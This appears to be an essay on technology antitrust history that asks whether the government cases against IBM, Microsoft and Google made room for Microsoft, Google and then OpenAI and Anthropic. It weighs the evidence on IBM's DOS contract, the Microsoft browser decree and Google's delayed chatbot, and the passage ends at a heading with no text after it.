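The committee gave the group until the summer of 1981, less than a year. Some observers thought IBM's normal process would have taken two or three years just to make the decisions, and Lowe later said that it took IBM four years and 300 people to do anything. To meet the deadline, his team bought most of the parts from other companies and sold the computer through outside retailers, including Sears. Frank Cary, the chief executive, protected the project by requiring any manager who objected to come to headquarters at once and explain why, and nobody did.

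Haste and cost also explain why IBM chose Intel. Its team picked Intel's 8088 processor over the better 8086, which was already available, because the 8088 was inexpensive and worked with hardware made for existing personal computers. Wu's specific evidence that IBM feared antitrust action concerns the operating system, so the claim that the lawsuit made room for Intel rests on little more than a general worry about antitrust at IBM.

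Microsoft was IBM's second choice for the operating system. CP/M was the leading operating system for personal computers, but its seller worried that working with IBM would mean giving away his company's secrets. Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first called in July 1980, bought a clone of CP/M and supplied that. If CP/M's seller had been less suspicious, Microsoft would probably not have won the contract.

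Wu concedes that IBM chose an open design for the PC mainly to build it quickly, but he says the lawsuit also influenced how IBM organized the work. Cary had moved IBM's smaller businesses into semi-independent units, partly to encourage new ideas and partly so that they could survive a court-ordered breakup, and one of those units built the PC.

Bresnahan and colleagues offer a different reason for the unit's independence. IBM had recently tried to compete with minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, but its 4300 was a compromise between the demands of several divisions, and customers largely rejected it. Managers concluded that a new product needed protection from the rest of the company. Both explanations could be right, but only theirs also explains why Lowe's team was allowed to ignore IBM's other divisions when it bought parts.

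Wu quotes a later article in which Grad says that separate pricing gave PC software makers a model to follow. But in the 1985 Computer History Museum interview, Grad said that any influence of the events of 1969 on how IBM's PC evolved was "pretty remotely indirect". The software that IBM began to charge for in 1969 did not include operating systems, which is what Microsoft supplied.

### Why Microsoft kept the right to sell to others

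IBM's contract with Microsoft was not exclusive, so other manufacturers could buy the same operating system, DOS, and make computers that ran the same programs as IBM's. Wu's argument is stronger here than for the PC's design, because an exclusive contract would have taken no longer to sign. He quotes a study of the deal by Joseph Porac, who gives two main reasons: IBM had had bad experiences managing operating systems and did not want to look after this one, and it had an "antitrust phobia" that made it reluctant to control small companies that might become competitors. Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris, in a book on the computer industry, also say that IBM feared lawsuits from software writers if it owned the system.

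IBM first contacted Microsoft in July 1980, when the trial still had almost a year to run and nobody at IBM could know that a new administration would drop the case. This timing counts against Langlois's objection that the PC, launched in 1981, appeared just as IBM was "savoring victory" over the government.

Bill Gates explained the contract differently in a 1994 interview quoted by Truth on the Market, saying that the key point of the negotiation was keeping the right to license DOS to other manufacturers. Microsoft charged IBM a low fixed fee with no royalty because it expected other companies to copy the PC and planned to make its money from them. Wu answers that a dominant company doesn't have to accept a tiny supplier's terms. But IBM was in a hurry, its first choice had fallen through, and Microsoft's price was low.

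Two other facts make fear of antitrust look like a weaker motive. According to Wu, IBM offered to buy CP/M outright, which a company afraid to own an operating system would not have done. IBM also kept the PC's crucial built-in code, the BIOS, to itself and expected copyright to stop anyone from making a fully compatible machine. So it probably did not expect that letting Microsoft sell DOS elsewhere would lead to serious competition from compatible computers. Compaq and others got around the copyright by writing their own BIOS without seeing IBM's.

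Bresnahan and colleagues note that IBM's top committee left few written records, so most of what historians know comes from second-hand accounts and Lowe's recollections. Haste, a low price and misplaced confidence in the BIOS are enough to explain the contract. Fear of antitrust action probably made IBM less inclined to push for more, but nobody has shown that it determined the terms.

It is also unclear how far the lawyers' caution reached. The reporter Paul Carroll, whom Wu quotes, wrote that IBM's executives could not analyse competitors and its developers could not buy a competitor's machine. Yet Bresnahan and colleagues write that the Boca Raton group studied how every personal computer on the market worked and was marketed. Either the rules did not apply to that group or its members ignored them.

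### The shares IBM bought and the shares it refused

Wu's most specific evidence of lasting caution comes from 1986, four years after the case ended, when Gates offered IBM a tenth of Microsoft and IBM declined. Lowe, who had led the PC project, said IBM did not want to look too dominant in PCs. Here a participant explained a specific decision, which is more than the evidence on the 1980 contract offers.

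IBM was not always afraid of such deals, however. In late 1982, less than a year after the government dropped its case, it bought 12 percent of Intel for $250 million. Langlois says IBM did this to keep a supplier in business. Supporters of Wu can argue that IBM could buy the stake only because the lawsuit was over, but the lawsuit was also over in 1986, when IBM turned down the Microsoft stake. It is also unclear how much that refusal mattered. A 10 percent stake would have been an excellent investment, but it would not have given IBM control of Microsoft or stopped Microsoft from selling DOS to other manufacturers.

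Wu also writes that IBM considered buying companies in the 1970s to get into small computers, and that its lawyers discouraged this. Atari was one candidate, but he says it is unclear whether antitrust stopped that deal.

### How IBM lost the standard it had set

The PC was an immediate success. In 1983 IBM sold 670,000 of them, while Apple sold 640,000 computers. IBM's PC business grew so large that, as a separate company, it would have been the third-largest computer maker in the world. By 1986 more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold came from other manufacturers.

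Bresnahan and colleagues blame a conflict between IBM's old and new businesses over assets they had to share, whether or not sharing suited them. They reject the idea that IBM was slow or badly managed. They also reject the replacement effect as an explanation of how IBM entered the PC market, because in 1980 the PC was not yet a substitute for anything important that IBM sold. One of the shared assets was IBM's reputation among corporate customers for reliable, conservative products that worked with what they already owned. This reputation helped the PC at first. Customers bought it and programmers wrote software for it because they expected an IBM product to succeed.

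As the PC grew, the same reputation caused conflict. Customers who bought both kinds of computer expected them to work together, and the mainframe divisions wanted the PC to follow their plans. A freestanding PC company would have cared only about compatibility with other PCs. Economists call this a diseconomy of scope, meaning a company does worse running two businesses together than apart. IBM resolved the conflict in favour of the mainframe business. The PC division lost its direct line to top management in 1983, and by early 1985 IBM had ended its independence.

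The result was the PS/2, a new line that IBM introduced in April 1987. Its internal connections suited IBM's plans for linking PCs to larger computers, but they did not follow the standard customers already used. IBM had also made the new design proprietary. Buyers stayed with the old standard, which Intel, Microsoft and the makers of compatible machines by then controlled in practice. The same economists give a similar account of Microsoft and the internet.

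This account explains a great deal without antitrust. IBM lost its lead years after the lawsuit ended, through decisions that nobody has traced to fear of the government. But the account explains how IBM lost control of the PC standard better than it explains why other companies could take it over. They could because IBM had left Microsoft free to sell them DOS in 1980, while the lawsuit was still under way. Bresnahan and colleagues would reply that IBM had to enter with an open design, because the PC market rewarded products that many companies could improve. That justifies using outside suppliers, but it doesn't show that IBM had to let Microsoft supply everyone else, although Wu mentions a theory that an exclusive contract would have slowed the PC's spread.

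The economists say that a company can escape this kind of conflict only by separating the two businesses, so the lawsuit might also have helped IBM if it encouraged that separation. If Wu is right that Cary made the PC unit independent partly to prepare for a breakup, the end of the case in 1982 removed one reason to keep it that way. The unit began to lose its independence the next year, but nobody has shown that the two events are connected.

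### What IBM might have done without the case

People would probably have moved beyond mainframes without the lawsuit, although Wu once told an interviewer that they might still be using them. Apple, Commodore and Tandy were selling personal computers before IBM entered the market. IBM had tried selling a single-user computer in the mid-1970s and found few buyers. It also did not yet see the PC as a threat to its main business, so it had little reason to suppress PCs. When IBM's mainframe business came under pressure about a decade later, the competition came more from minicomputers and workstations than from PCs.

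The more serious possibility is that an IBM with no fear of the government would have bought DOS or insisted on exclusive rights to it. Compaq and Dell could not then have easily obtained the same software, and Microsoft would have stayed much smaller for longer. The failure of the PS/2 doesn't show that this plan would have failed, because customers in 1987 could buy compatible machines that would not have existed in the same form if IBM had controlled DOS. But competitors could still have used CP/M, and Apple was also selling to businesses. Wu thinks that Apple's closed Macintosh might have become the standard office computer if the IBM PC had not existed, leaving less room for independent makers of software and disk drives.

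No other company provides a clean comparison with IBM. Xerox had built an advanced personal computer by 1973 but did not sell one until the 1980s, which suggests that a large company could miss the opportunity without being on trial. However, Xerox also had antitrust troubles and had to license its copier patents to competitors.

The lawsuit may have helped competitors by leading IBM to raise its prices, an effect that Wu's supporters seldom mention. The law professor Richard Epstein, whom Truth on the Market quotes, says that IBM lost market share by raising its prices, and that the smaller share strengthened its legal defence. By his figures, the share fell from about 50 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1982, and IBM cut its prices only after the government dropped the case. These figures are not comparable with the 70 percent in the press reports of 1967, which presumably defined the market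 more narrowly. If Epstein is right, the case helped other computer makers while it lasted, but IBM's customers paid higher prices.

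## Microsoft, 1998 to 2011: did the lawsuit make room for Google?

By the mid-1990s Microsoft held the position that IBM had lost, and programmers wrote for Windows first. The government sued in May 1998, four months before Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google. Unlike the IBM case, this one produced a verdict, a breakup order that an appeals court threw out, and a consent decree that lasted until 2011. None of them dealt with web search. Most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser, and those who credit the case with Google's rise argue mostly that Microsoft's managers were too worried about the government to use the browser against Google.

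### Why a web browser threatened Windows

Windows was strong because so many programs ran on it, more than 70,000 according to the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so developers write first for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most programs. Jackson called this the applications barrier to entry. IBM had faced it with its own operating system, OS/2 Warp. The company spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers, but got only about 2,500 programs and at most a tenth of the market. It stopped trying to compete with Windows in 1996.

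Middleware offered a way around the barrier. It sits between the operating system and other programs and provides services they would otherwise get from the operating system. A program that relies only on middleware will run on any computer that has it. Netscape's browser, Navigator, ran on more than 15 operating systems and shipped with Java, a Sun Microsystems technology meant to let developers write a program once and run it anywhere. If enough developers wrote for Navigator and Java, customers would have less reason to insist on Windows. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, warned his managers about this in a May 1995 memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave".

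The threat was still distant. Navigator and Java together offered developers fewer than 1,000 functions to build on, against nearly 10,000 in Windows 98. Microsoft acted early anyway, and in June 1995 its executives tried to persuade Netscape to leave the Windows browser platform to Microsoft. When that failed, Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and stopped PC makers from removing it. It offered AOL a prominent place in Windows if AOL would favour Explorer, and it built a version of Java whose programs often ran only on Windows.

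Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 70 percent in early 1996 to around 50 percent in late summer 1998, while Explorer's rose from about 5 percent to around 50. Explorer had improved a great deal, and by late 1996 the average user could not tell the two apart. But Jackson found that these improvements alone would have won Explorer far fewer users, and far more slowly.

### The breakup order and its reversal

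The government had already sued Microsoft in 1994, over its licensing terms, and settled. According to Picker, Gates said afterwards that none of the people running Microsoft's seven divisions would change anything, and that the one man in charge of licences would read the agreement.

The 1998 case moved quickly. After a 76-day trial, Jackson ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating system monopoly, tried to monopolize browsers, and tied Explorer to Windows. On 7 June he ordered the company split in two, with one part keeping Windows and the other getting everything else, including Explorer and Office. He held a single hearing on the remedy, refused to take evidence about it, and explained his order in four paragraphs. One of his reasons was that the government had won and so had some entitlement to the remedy it wanted.

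On 28 June 2001, the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that Microsoft had used illegal means to protect its Windows monopoly (*United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2001). The judges reversed the finding on browsers, because the government had never properly defined a browser market, and sent the tying claim back to be judged under a more lenient test. They cancelled the breakup because Jackson had refused to hear evidence on it, had not explained how it would restore competition, and had based it on findings that no longer stood. They also sent the case to a new judge because Jackson had been giving secret interviews to reporters.

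The courts that condemned Microsoft never found that Netscape would have beaten it. Microsoft argued that nobody had proved Netscape or Java would ever have weakened Windows. The appeals court answered that the government did not need to prove this, since nobody could "confidently reconstruct" how a product would have developed without the misconduct. It was enough that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have helped to preserve the monopoly. The judges called this test "edentulous", meaning toothless, and wanted a clearer causal link before anyone broke up the company. Jackson, the trial judge, had also found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to Windows.

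### What the decree required

The Justice Department settled in November 2001, and the new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the settlement a year later. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), Microsoft could not punish a PC maker for selling rival software, and it had to license Windows to the larger makers on uniform terms. PC makers could put rival browsers on the desktop and set them to start automatically. Users could hide Microsoft's programs and choose others as defaults. Microsoft also had to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own middleware relied on, and to license the protocols that let Windows PCs communicate with its servers. Three software experts helped enforce the judgment.

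Nine states thought the settlement too weak and asked the court for stricter penalties. eWeek described the settlement as "considerably more lenient" than the states' proposal, and noted that Microsoft was already preparing to license 113 protocols while the court considered their request. The judge rejected most of what the states wanted. The litigation did not end until June 2004, when the appeals court rejected the last challenge, according to *U.S. v. Microsoft* (Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee, 2005). Schmalensee had been Microsoft's economic witness at the trial.

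The protocol licences caused the most trouble. Microsoft agreed in 2006 to extend that part of the decree by two years because its technical documentation was so poor. In 2009 the U.S. Department of Justice sought another 18 months for the same reason (*Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment*). The federal rules on PC makers and browsers had lapsed in November 2007, and the last provisions expired on 12 May 2011.

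### Did the remedy work?

The government thought so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credits the decree with protecting browsers, media players and messaging software, and with helping to create conditions for cloud services and mobile devices to develop. It also correctly observes that Microsoft no longer dominated the industry as it had in 1998, but it offers no comparison to show that the decree caused the change.

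The economist Carl Shapiro, who had testified for the states that wanted a tougher order, judged the remedy by whether it had restored the competition that Microsoft suppressed. In his 2009 article "Microsoft: A Remedial Failure", he concluded that it had not. The applications barrier still protected Windows. Bert Foer, president of the American Antitrust Institute, called the remedy "a slap on the wrist" and pointed out that Windows still ran about 90 percent of personal computers, according to the law firm Wells Drew.

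Browsers did become competitive again, and the decree has a better claim to some of the credit for that. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011) points out that Firefox, the main challenger, grew mostly out of code left over from Netscape. Microsoft had crushed Netscape, but some of Netscape's work survived in a browser that competed under the decree's protection. But distribution had also changed. Only about 5 percent of Netscape's installations had come from downloads, and the rest had come through PC makers, internet providers and corporate deals that Microsoft could influence. The American Action Forum argues that once households had broadband, people could simply download another browser.

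Europe imposed stronger remedies. In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and made it offer a version of Windows without its media player. Picker reports that Microsoft sold 1,787 copies of that version in Europe over a period in which it sold 35.5 million of the ordinary one. From 2009 the Commission made Microsoft show European users a menu of rival browsers. Microsoft's browser share in Europe then fell from just over 50 percent in January 2009 to 3.1 percent in January 2018, but it also fell from about 73 to 4.5 percent in the United States, where there was no menu.

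Shapiro's judgment is compatible with the succession claim, because the case could have protected a company in another market even if the decree failed to open the market for operating systems. But his judgment means that any such protection must have come mainly from Microsoft's caution.

### Google's route through Microsoft's browser

After Netscape's defeat, Microsoft supplied the browser for more than nine in ten web users. It could have made its own search service hard to avoid, blocked Google's add-on software, or made Google's site harder to reach, and few people would have had another browser to switch to. Zingales has this power in mind when he says the case slowed Microsoft's ability to monopolize search, and the dates are a fair test of that claim.

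| Date | The case against Microsoft | Google and search |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | The government sues in May; the trial opens in October | Page and Brin found Google in September |
| 2000 | Jackson orders the breakup in June | Google starts supplying Yahoo's search results in June and releases its toolbar in December |
| 2001–2002 | Appeal ruling, settlement and decree | AOL chooses Google as its search supplier in May 2002 |
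| 2005 | The decree is in force | Microsoft launches a search engine built on its own technology |
| 2006–2007 | Microsoft accepts an extension; the federal browser rules lapse | Google complains about Internet Explorer 7 and then about Windows Vista |
| 2008–2009 | Only the protocol rules remain in the federal decree | Google launches the Chrome browser; Microsoft relaunches its search engine as Bing |

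Google was smallest and most vulnerable between 1999 and 2002, when Microsoft faced a breakup order or was negotiating its way out of one. That timing supports the claim that the lawsuit made room for Google, but Microsoft showed little sign of wanting to hurt Google in those years. It had opened MSN Search at about the time Google was founded (nearly a year earlier, according to the American Action Forum) as one more feature of its MSN website, and it rented the technology from other companies. The American Action Forum says search did not become a priority for Microsoft until 2009, but that date is too late, because Microsoft had built its own engine by 2005. By then, Google was already the leading search engine in the United States. Fear of the government cannot have stopped Microsoft from attacking a company it had not yet recognized as a threat.

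Microsoft favoured its own search service in Internet Explorer 6, which sent searches typed into the address bar to MSN Search unless the user or the PC maker had changed the setting. Google grew anyway, because people went to its site or installed its toolbar, which put a Google search box inside Explorer.

The toolbar is the best example of a product Microsoft might have stopped. Greenstein thinks the old Microsoft would have retaliated against such a direct challenge, but this time Microsoft did not. The decree did not clearly protect the toolbar, because its ban on retaliation covered software that competed with Windows or Microsoft's middleware, and an add-on for Microsoft's own browser arguably competed with neither. If the case protected the toolbar, it did so by making Microsoft more cautious about retaliating.

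### Google's two complaints

By 2006 Google was large enough to invoke the decree itself. That spring it complained to the Justice Department and the European Commission that the new search box in Internet Explorer 7 would steer people to MSN. Google then handled between 40 and 50 percent of American searches, and MSN little more than 10. The department found no problem, because the box kept whatever search engine the user or PC maker had already chosen, and users could easily change it. In the same month Dell agreed to ship PCs with Google's software and Google as the default search engine.

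So the government did not read the decree as requiring Microsoft to spare Google. Caution may still have influenced the design. Without court oversight, Microsoft might have reset everyone's default search to MSN and forbidden Dell to change it, which is close to how it had treated Netscape.

Google's next complaint got further. Google told the department that Windows Vista's built-in tool for searching files on a user's own computer slowed down Google's competing product and was hard for users to turn off. Thomas Barnett, the head of the Antitrust Division, whose former law firm had represented Microsoft, urged state officials to reject the complaint. Several states pursued it anyway, and in June 2007 Microsoft agreed to let users and PC makers choose a different default program for searching their files.

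Google's complaint about desktop software is the clearest case of the decree helping Google, but the benefit was small. Google had already led web search for several years, and in 2011 it discontinued the desktop product that the complaint was meant to protect.

### How far the caution went

Other evidence suggests that the case did change Microsoft's behaviour. In the summer of 2001 the company was preparing "smart tags", a browser feature that would have turned words on any website into links of Microsoft's choosing. This might have drawn a lot of traffic away from other companies' pages. Microsoft dropped the feature after a public outcry, the day before the appeal ruling. Two weeks after the ruling, and before it had agreed to any decree, it announced that PC makers could remove Explorer's icon from Windows.

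Microsoft also made this caution part of how it worked. *U.S. Antitrust Case*, the company's archive of the litigation, records that its board set up an antitrust compliance committee in November 2002. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive in 2000, told his staff to settle every private antitrust suit whatever it cost, according to Greenstein. Axios' *For tech, antitrust is a fatal distraction* (2019) reports that lawyers became part of software development, and that Microsoft kept its products apart while Google and Apple were combining theirs. When the decree expired, Microsoft told reporters that the experience had "changed us", according to AFP's *US anti-trust oversight of Microsoft ends Thursday* (2011).

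The most direct testimony about Google appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2018. Charles Duhigg reported that Microsoft could have used its browser to discourage people from going to Google, but that a new culture of compliance after the trial kept it from doing so. This is a recollection from well over a decade later, however, and nobody has published a document from the time that shows Microsoft's managers considering the idea and rejecting it for legal reasons. There is much better evidence of a legal motive for IBM's decision to charge for software. Greenstein, who believes that Microsoft changed, says that only a few executives know whether the cause was the judge's oversight or the company's wish to repair its reputation, and that they aren't talking.

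Microsoft still acted boldly in some areas. Four months after the appeal ruling, it released Windows XP with its media player and messaging program built in. In 2008 it offered $44.6 billion for Yahoo, mainly to catch up with Google in search.

Microsoft's media player is a useful comparison when considering what the company would have done to Google without antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft put the player on nearly every PC in the world, and the European remedy barely changed that. Picker notes that Apple won digital music anyway with the iPod, launched in October 2001. Bundling had beaten Netscape, but it did not win Microsoft every market it wanted.

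Nobody can test what would have happened without the case, but some versions are more credible than others. Microsoft might well have blocked Google's toolbar or locked the default search setting once it took Google seriously, in about 2003. Google would then have grown more slowly and paid more for distribution, but it would still have had the better search engine, contracts with Yahoo and AOL, and several years' head start. Zingales's version implies that Google would not exist in anything like its present form. That would have required Microsoft to understand the value of search around 2000, and its conduct suggests that it did not.

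### What Bill Gates said about phones

Gates made the best-known statement about how the case hurt Microsoft. At a *New York Times* conference in November 2019, he said that without it people would be using Windows Mobile instead of Android, Google's phone operating system. He said he had been too distracted and that Microsoft was three months late with a release that Motorola would have used on a phone.

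If Gates is right, the case helped Google in phones, not in search, by distracting Microsoft's leaders. He was in a position to know what occupied his time, but he also had a reason to put some of the blame on the government. He did say that he had "screwed that up", and in June of the same year he had called losing to Android his greatest mistake and attributed it to his own mismanagement.

The dates fit poorly with Gates's claim that the case distracted him. Google bought Android in 2005, Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and Motorola's first big Android phone went on sale in late 2009, a decade after the trial finished. Gates had stepped down as chief executive in January 2000 and left full-time work at Microsoft in the middle of 2008. The European case was still running and still a distraction, but it must have been a smaller one than in 1999.

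Microsoft launched Windows CE, its system for small devices, in 1996, and had a range of Windows phones on sale when the iPhone appeared. Evans argues that to win, Microsoft would have had to write a new operating system that could not run Windows programs, publish the code, and give it away. Google could afford to do that because it earned its money from advertising, while Microsoft earned its money by selling operating systems. A Motorola release three months earlier would not have changed that difference.

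Greenstein's explanation is that software makers who had watched the trial no longer trusted Microsoft as a partner. This fits the dates better than the idea that the lawsuit distracted Microsoft, because distrust can last for years after a case ends. But it is hard to say how much distrust mattered, since Nokia and BlackBerry had no such reputation and also lost.

### Protecting Windows

Microsoft's internal conflicts may have done more than the lawsuit to make room for Google. Bresnahan and colleagues blame the decline of IBM's PC business on its quarrel with the mainframe divisions, and they describe a similar conflict at Microsoft. In the mid-1990s Microsoft gave its internet work to a separate group under Brad Silverberg. His team wanted Explorer to run on every kind of computer and to become a platform of its own. Jim Allchin, who ran the main Windows group, wanted the browser to help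 sell Windows. Gates took Allchin's side in 1997, and the browser went back under Windows.

The government sued the following year. What followed looks much like the replacement effect. Once Microsoft had won the browser war, it had no reason to make the web better for running programs, because good web programs would have made Windows matter less. It released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and did not release version 7 until 2006. In 1999 its own engineers had invented a way for a web page to fetch new information without reloading, for an online version of the Outlook email program. Google used the technique to build Gmail and Google Maps.

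Microsoft also gave up search advertising for commercial reasons, not legal ones. In 2000 it briefly sold advertisements next to MSN's search results, the business that later made Google rich, and then dropped them. According to a 2009 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, managers worried that they would take sales from the banner advertisements MSN already sold.

This account does not rule out a role for the lawsuit, and the two may have reinforced each other. Microsoft's defence at trial was that Explorer and Windows formed a single product, and it could hardly turn its browser into an independent business while arguing that in court. Still, Gates had made his choice before the lawsuit began. Greenstein, who co-wrote the study of these internal conflicts, also thinks the trial made Microsoft more restrained.

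### Microsoft came back

IBM never regained its place at the centre of computing, but Microsoft very nearly did. It kept Windows and Office, and the web at first made it richer because people needed a PC to get online. Evans estimates that the number of PCs in the world grew from perhaps 100 million in 1995 to 1.5 billion. Microsoft then built Azure, which rents out computing power over the internet, and opened it to paying customers in 2010. By 2017 Microsoft was the third most valuable American company, at $644 billion, according to figures Picker quotes. He says it has "clearly recovered" and succeeded in the cloud.

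A Microsoft split in two might have had more trouble building Azure. When the company fought the breakup in 2000, Gates offered to testify that it would devastate a planned platform for web-based programs that people could use from many kinds of device. The plan resembled cloud computing, but it was not Azure, and Gates had an interest in opposing the breakup. Still, Azure drew on Microsoft's whole range, because it sold to businesses that already used Windows servers and Office. The appeal ruling that cancelled the breakup kept those products in one company.

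Microsoft went on to fund Google's strongest rival, but supporters of the succession claim tend to end the story before that, when Google takes over. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research company, and agreed to supply the computing power it needed. Microsoft became OpenAI's main early backer, and the models that OpenAI trained on Microsoft's Azure cloud became the most serious challenge to Google's search business in 20 years.

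## Google, 2020 to 2026: did the lawsuits make room for OpenAI and Anthropic?

In October 2020 the Justice Department and 11 states sued Google, accusing it of protecting a search monopoly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make Google their default search engine. In January 2023 the department and eight states sued again, this time over the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. The government won both cases, and both judges refused to break up the company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two complaints, using a technique that Google researchers had invented.

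ChatGPT appeared 25 months after the search complaint against Google and 20 months before any court had ruled against the company, so no remedy can have helped it launch. The succession claim seems to fit because a giant facing a lawsuit lost the lead in a new technology to a much smaller company, but before the launch the suit could only have mattered by making Google more cautious, distracting its managers, or influencing people who might fund or join a rival.

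### Two timelines

| Date | AI | The cases against Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Google researchers publish the transformer design; OpenAI releases its first GPT models; Microsoft invests in OpenAI | The Justice Department announces a review of large online platforms in July 2019 |
| 2020 | Google trains LaMDA, a model built for conversation, and keeps it internal; OpenAI releases GPT-3 | The search complaint, 20 October |
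| 2021–2022 | Google discloses LaMDA; former OpenAI employees found Anthropic; OpenAI launches ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 | The two sides prepare for the search trial |
| 2023 | Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March | The advertising complaint in January; the search trial in the autumn |
| 2024 | Google renames Bard as Gemini and adds AI summaries to its search results; Apple starts building ChatGPT into its devices in December | The judge rules in August that Google illegally kept its search monopoly |
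| 2025–2026 | By March 2025 ChatGPT handles about 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app about 140 million | The advertising ruling in April 2025; search remedies in September and a final judgment in December; appeals in 2026; no breakup of the advertising business in September 2026 |

OpenAI's rise began before the case against Google. It released its first GPT model in 2018, and Microsoft first invested in the company in July 2019, the month the Justice Department announced its review. GPT-3, which persuaded many researchers that making models larger would keep improving them, came out a few months before the complaint. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, not Google, to start their company.

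The department argued in its complaint, quoted by Showalter and Edelson, that "new search models are denied the tools to become true rivals". For search engines this was largely right. Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia gave two examples in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025. Neeva, a start-up, built an AI-based search engine but could not compete without better distribution, and left the market. Microsoft put AI into Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop computers, yet no new distributor made Bing its default.

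ChatGPT got around the problem because people did not think of it as a search engine and went to it directly. It had more than 100 million daily users by December 2024, the month Apple began building it into its devices. Google's contracts protected the place where people typed searches, which ChatGPT did not need, so its growth is a good example of Evans's point about platform shifts.

### Why Google held back its chatbot

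Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. Earlier language models read text in sequence, so training took longer as the text grew. A transformer records each word's position at the start, which lets many chips work on the text at once and lets the model learn relationships between words that are far apart in a document. Google was better placed than almost anyone to use the design. According to Showalter and Edelson, it was one of only two or three companies that had enough data of their own in 2018 to train a large language model. It had also spent years designing its own AI chips.

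Google built on the transformer, launching the language model BERT in 2018 and training LaMDA two years later, but it offered the public no chatbot until 2023. Showalter and Edelson see this as captured innovation, their term for when a monopolist invents something that threatens its business, keeps it off the market as long as possible, and then releases it only as an add-on to the old product. The idea resembles the replacement effect, except that the monopolist does develop the new product and then withholds it.

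They give two reasons why Google would do this. It already had nearly all of the search market, so a better way of answering questions could win it few new customers. A chatbot was also hard to fit into a business that earns its money from ads beside search results. Google's later choices are consistent with this. Once it had a chatbot, it put most of its effort into adding the technology to search, photos and its other existing products, whereas OpenAI set out to build new kinds of business.

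Testimony from the 2025 remedies hearing adds some support. A Google manager said that the company tracked how much chatbots were "cannibalizing" search, and found that Gemini was not yet diverting many queries. She also said that Google wanted to send shopping questions from Gemini back to search, where it could earn money from ads. This shows that Google considered the conflict between the two products, but not that the conflict kept LaMDA off the market in 2020.

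The theory does not easily explain why Google published the invention. AT&T hid its answering machine, but Google described the transformer in a public paper that anyone could build on, and OpenAI did. A company trying to bury a threat would have been unlikely to publish the details. Perhaps Google's researchers were used to publishing and its product managers were, separately, used to waiting, and its leaders did not see in 2017 what the paper would lead to.

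News reports from December 2022 give a simpler explanation for the delay, which Showalter and Edelson also mention. Google's leaders worried that a chatbot would harm the company's reputation. The worry was reasonable, since transformers reproduce patterns in text without checking facts and can produce convincing falsehoods. In February 2023, Google's first public demonstration of Bard included a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

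A wrong answer from a start-up disappoints a few early users, but one from a company that billions of people rely on for facts puts its main business at risk. IBM's PC division had the same difficulty, according to Bresnahan and colleagues, because it shared a reputation for reliability with the mainframe business. On this reading, Google would have moved slowly even if it had faced strong competition in search. The replacement effect and the fear of embarrassment both gave Google reason to wait, and the available accounts don't show which mattered more.

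Google lost people as well as time by delaying LaMDA's release. The lead engineers on LaMDA left in frustration in 2021 to work on similar projects elsewhere, and by 2023 every author of the transformer paper had left. The LaMDA engineers left because Google would not release what they had made, not because of a lawsuit, which Wu suggested might encourage talented employees to leave a monopolist.

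Showalter and Edelson credit ChatGPT with ending the delay. Google's executives treated it as a threat to the company's existence, called in the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and had Bard ready within four months. (The article misdates ChatGPT's launch to 20 November 2023. The year matters, because by then the judge had already heard the witnesses in the search trial.)

### Was the lawsuit part of the reason?

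Showalter and Edelson argue elsewhere in their article that antitrust cases forced inventions out of IBM and AT&T. They had good reason to include Google's lawsuit if they thought it mattered to the chatbot, but they credit competition instead. This is only mild evidence that the lawsuit didn't matter, because legal advice rarely reaches the newspapers. Historians learned why IBM began charging for software mainly from memoirs and interviews recorded years later, and someone at Google may yet give a similar account of LaMDA.

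It's not obvious why the suit would have discouraged Google from launching a chatbot. The complaint attacked payments for default placement, which had nothing to do with chatbots. A launch might even have helped Google's lawyers, who later argued that AI had made search more competitive. Nor did the case stop Google from moving quickly once a competitor appeared. Google opened Bard to the public six months before the search trial and added AI summaries to its search page in May 2024, while Mehta was still deciding whether the company had broken the law.

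Baidu, China's leading search company, faced no lawsuit like Google's and had been training language models since 2019, yet it too released its chatbot only in March 2023, the same month as Bard. The comparison is imperfect because China's government was tightening its control over technology companies in those years, but it suggests that search companies had reasons to wait besides antitrust lawsuits.

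Google might also have avoided making ChatGPT harder to reach because it stood accused of shutting out rivals. Many people reached ChatGPT through Google's Chrome browser or, later, on phones that ran Google's Android software, much as Google's first users had reached its site through Microsoft's browser. This is conjecture, as it was for Microsoft and Google's toolbar, and it is weaker here because people could also use ChatGPT on Apple's devices.

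The best-documented effect of the suit on AI companies is that Google loosened its contracts. Its revenue-sharing agreements had limited how far phone makers and carriers could install and promote rival assistants. AT&T had worried that adding one from Perplexity, an AI search company, might breach its agreement. In February 2025 Google amended its contract with Motorola and Lenovo to make clear that AI apps did not count as rival search services. A few weeks before the remedies hearing, it wrote to three Android partners to waive the clauses that restricted rival assistants. Mehta called these changes a "prophylactic effect" of the case.

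This helped, but it came late and mostly benefited companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. By OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT already had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. The companies in the court record that gained a place on Motorola's phones were Perplexity and Microsoft. Perplexity's app was not on the home screen, and users could not call it up by voice.

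### How AI changed the case

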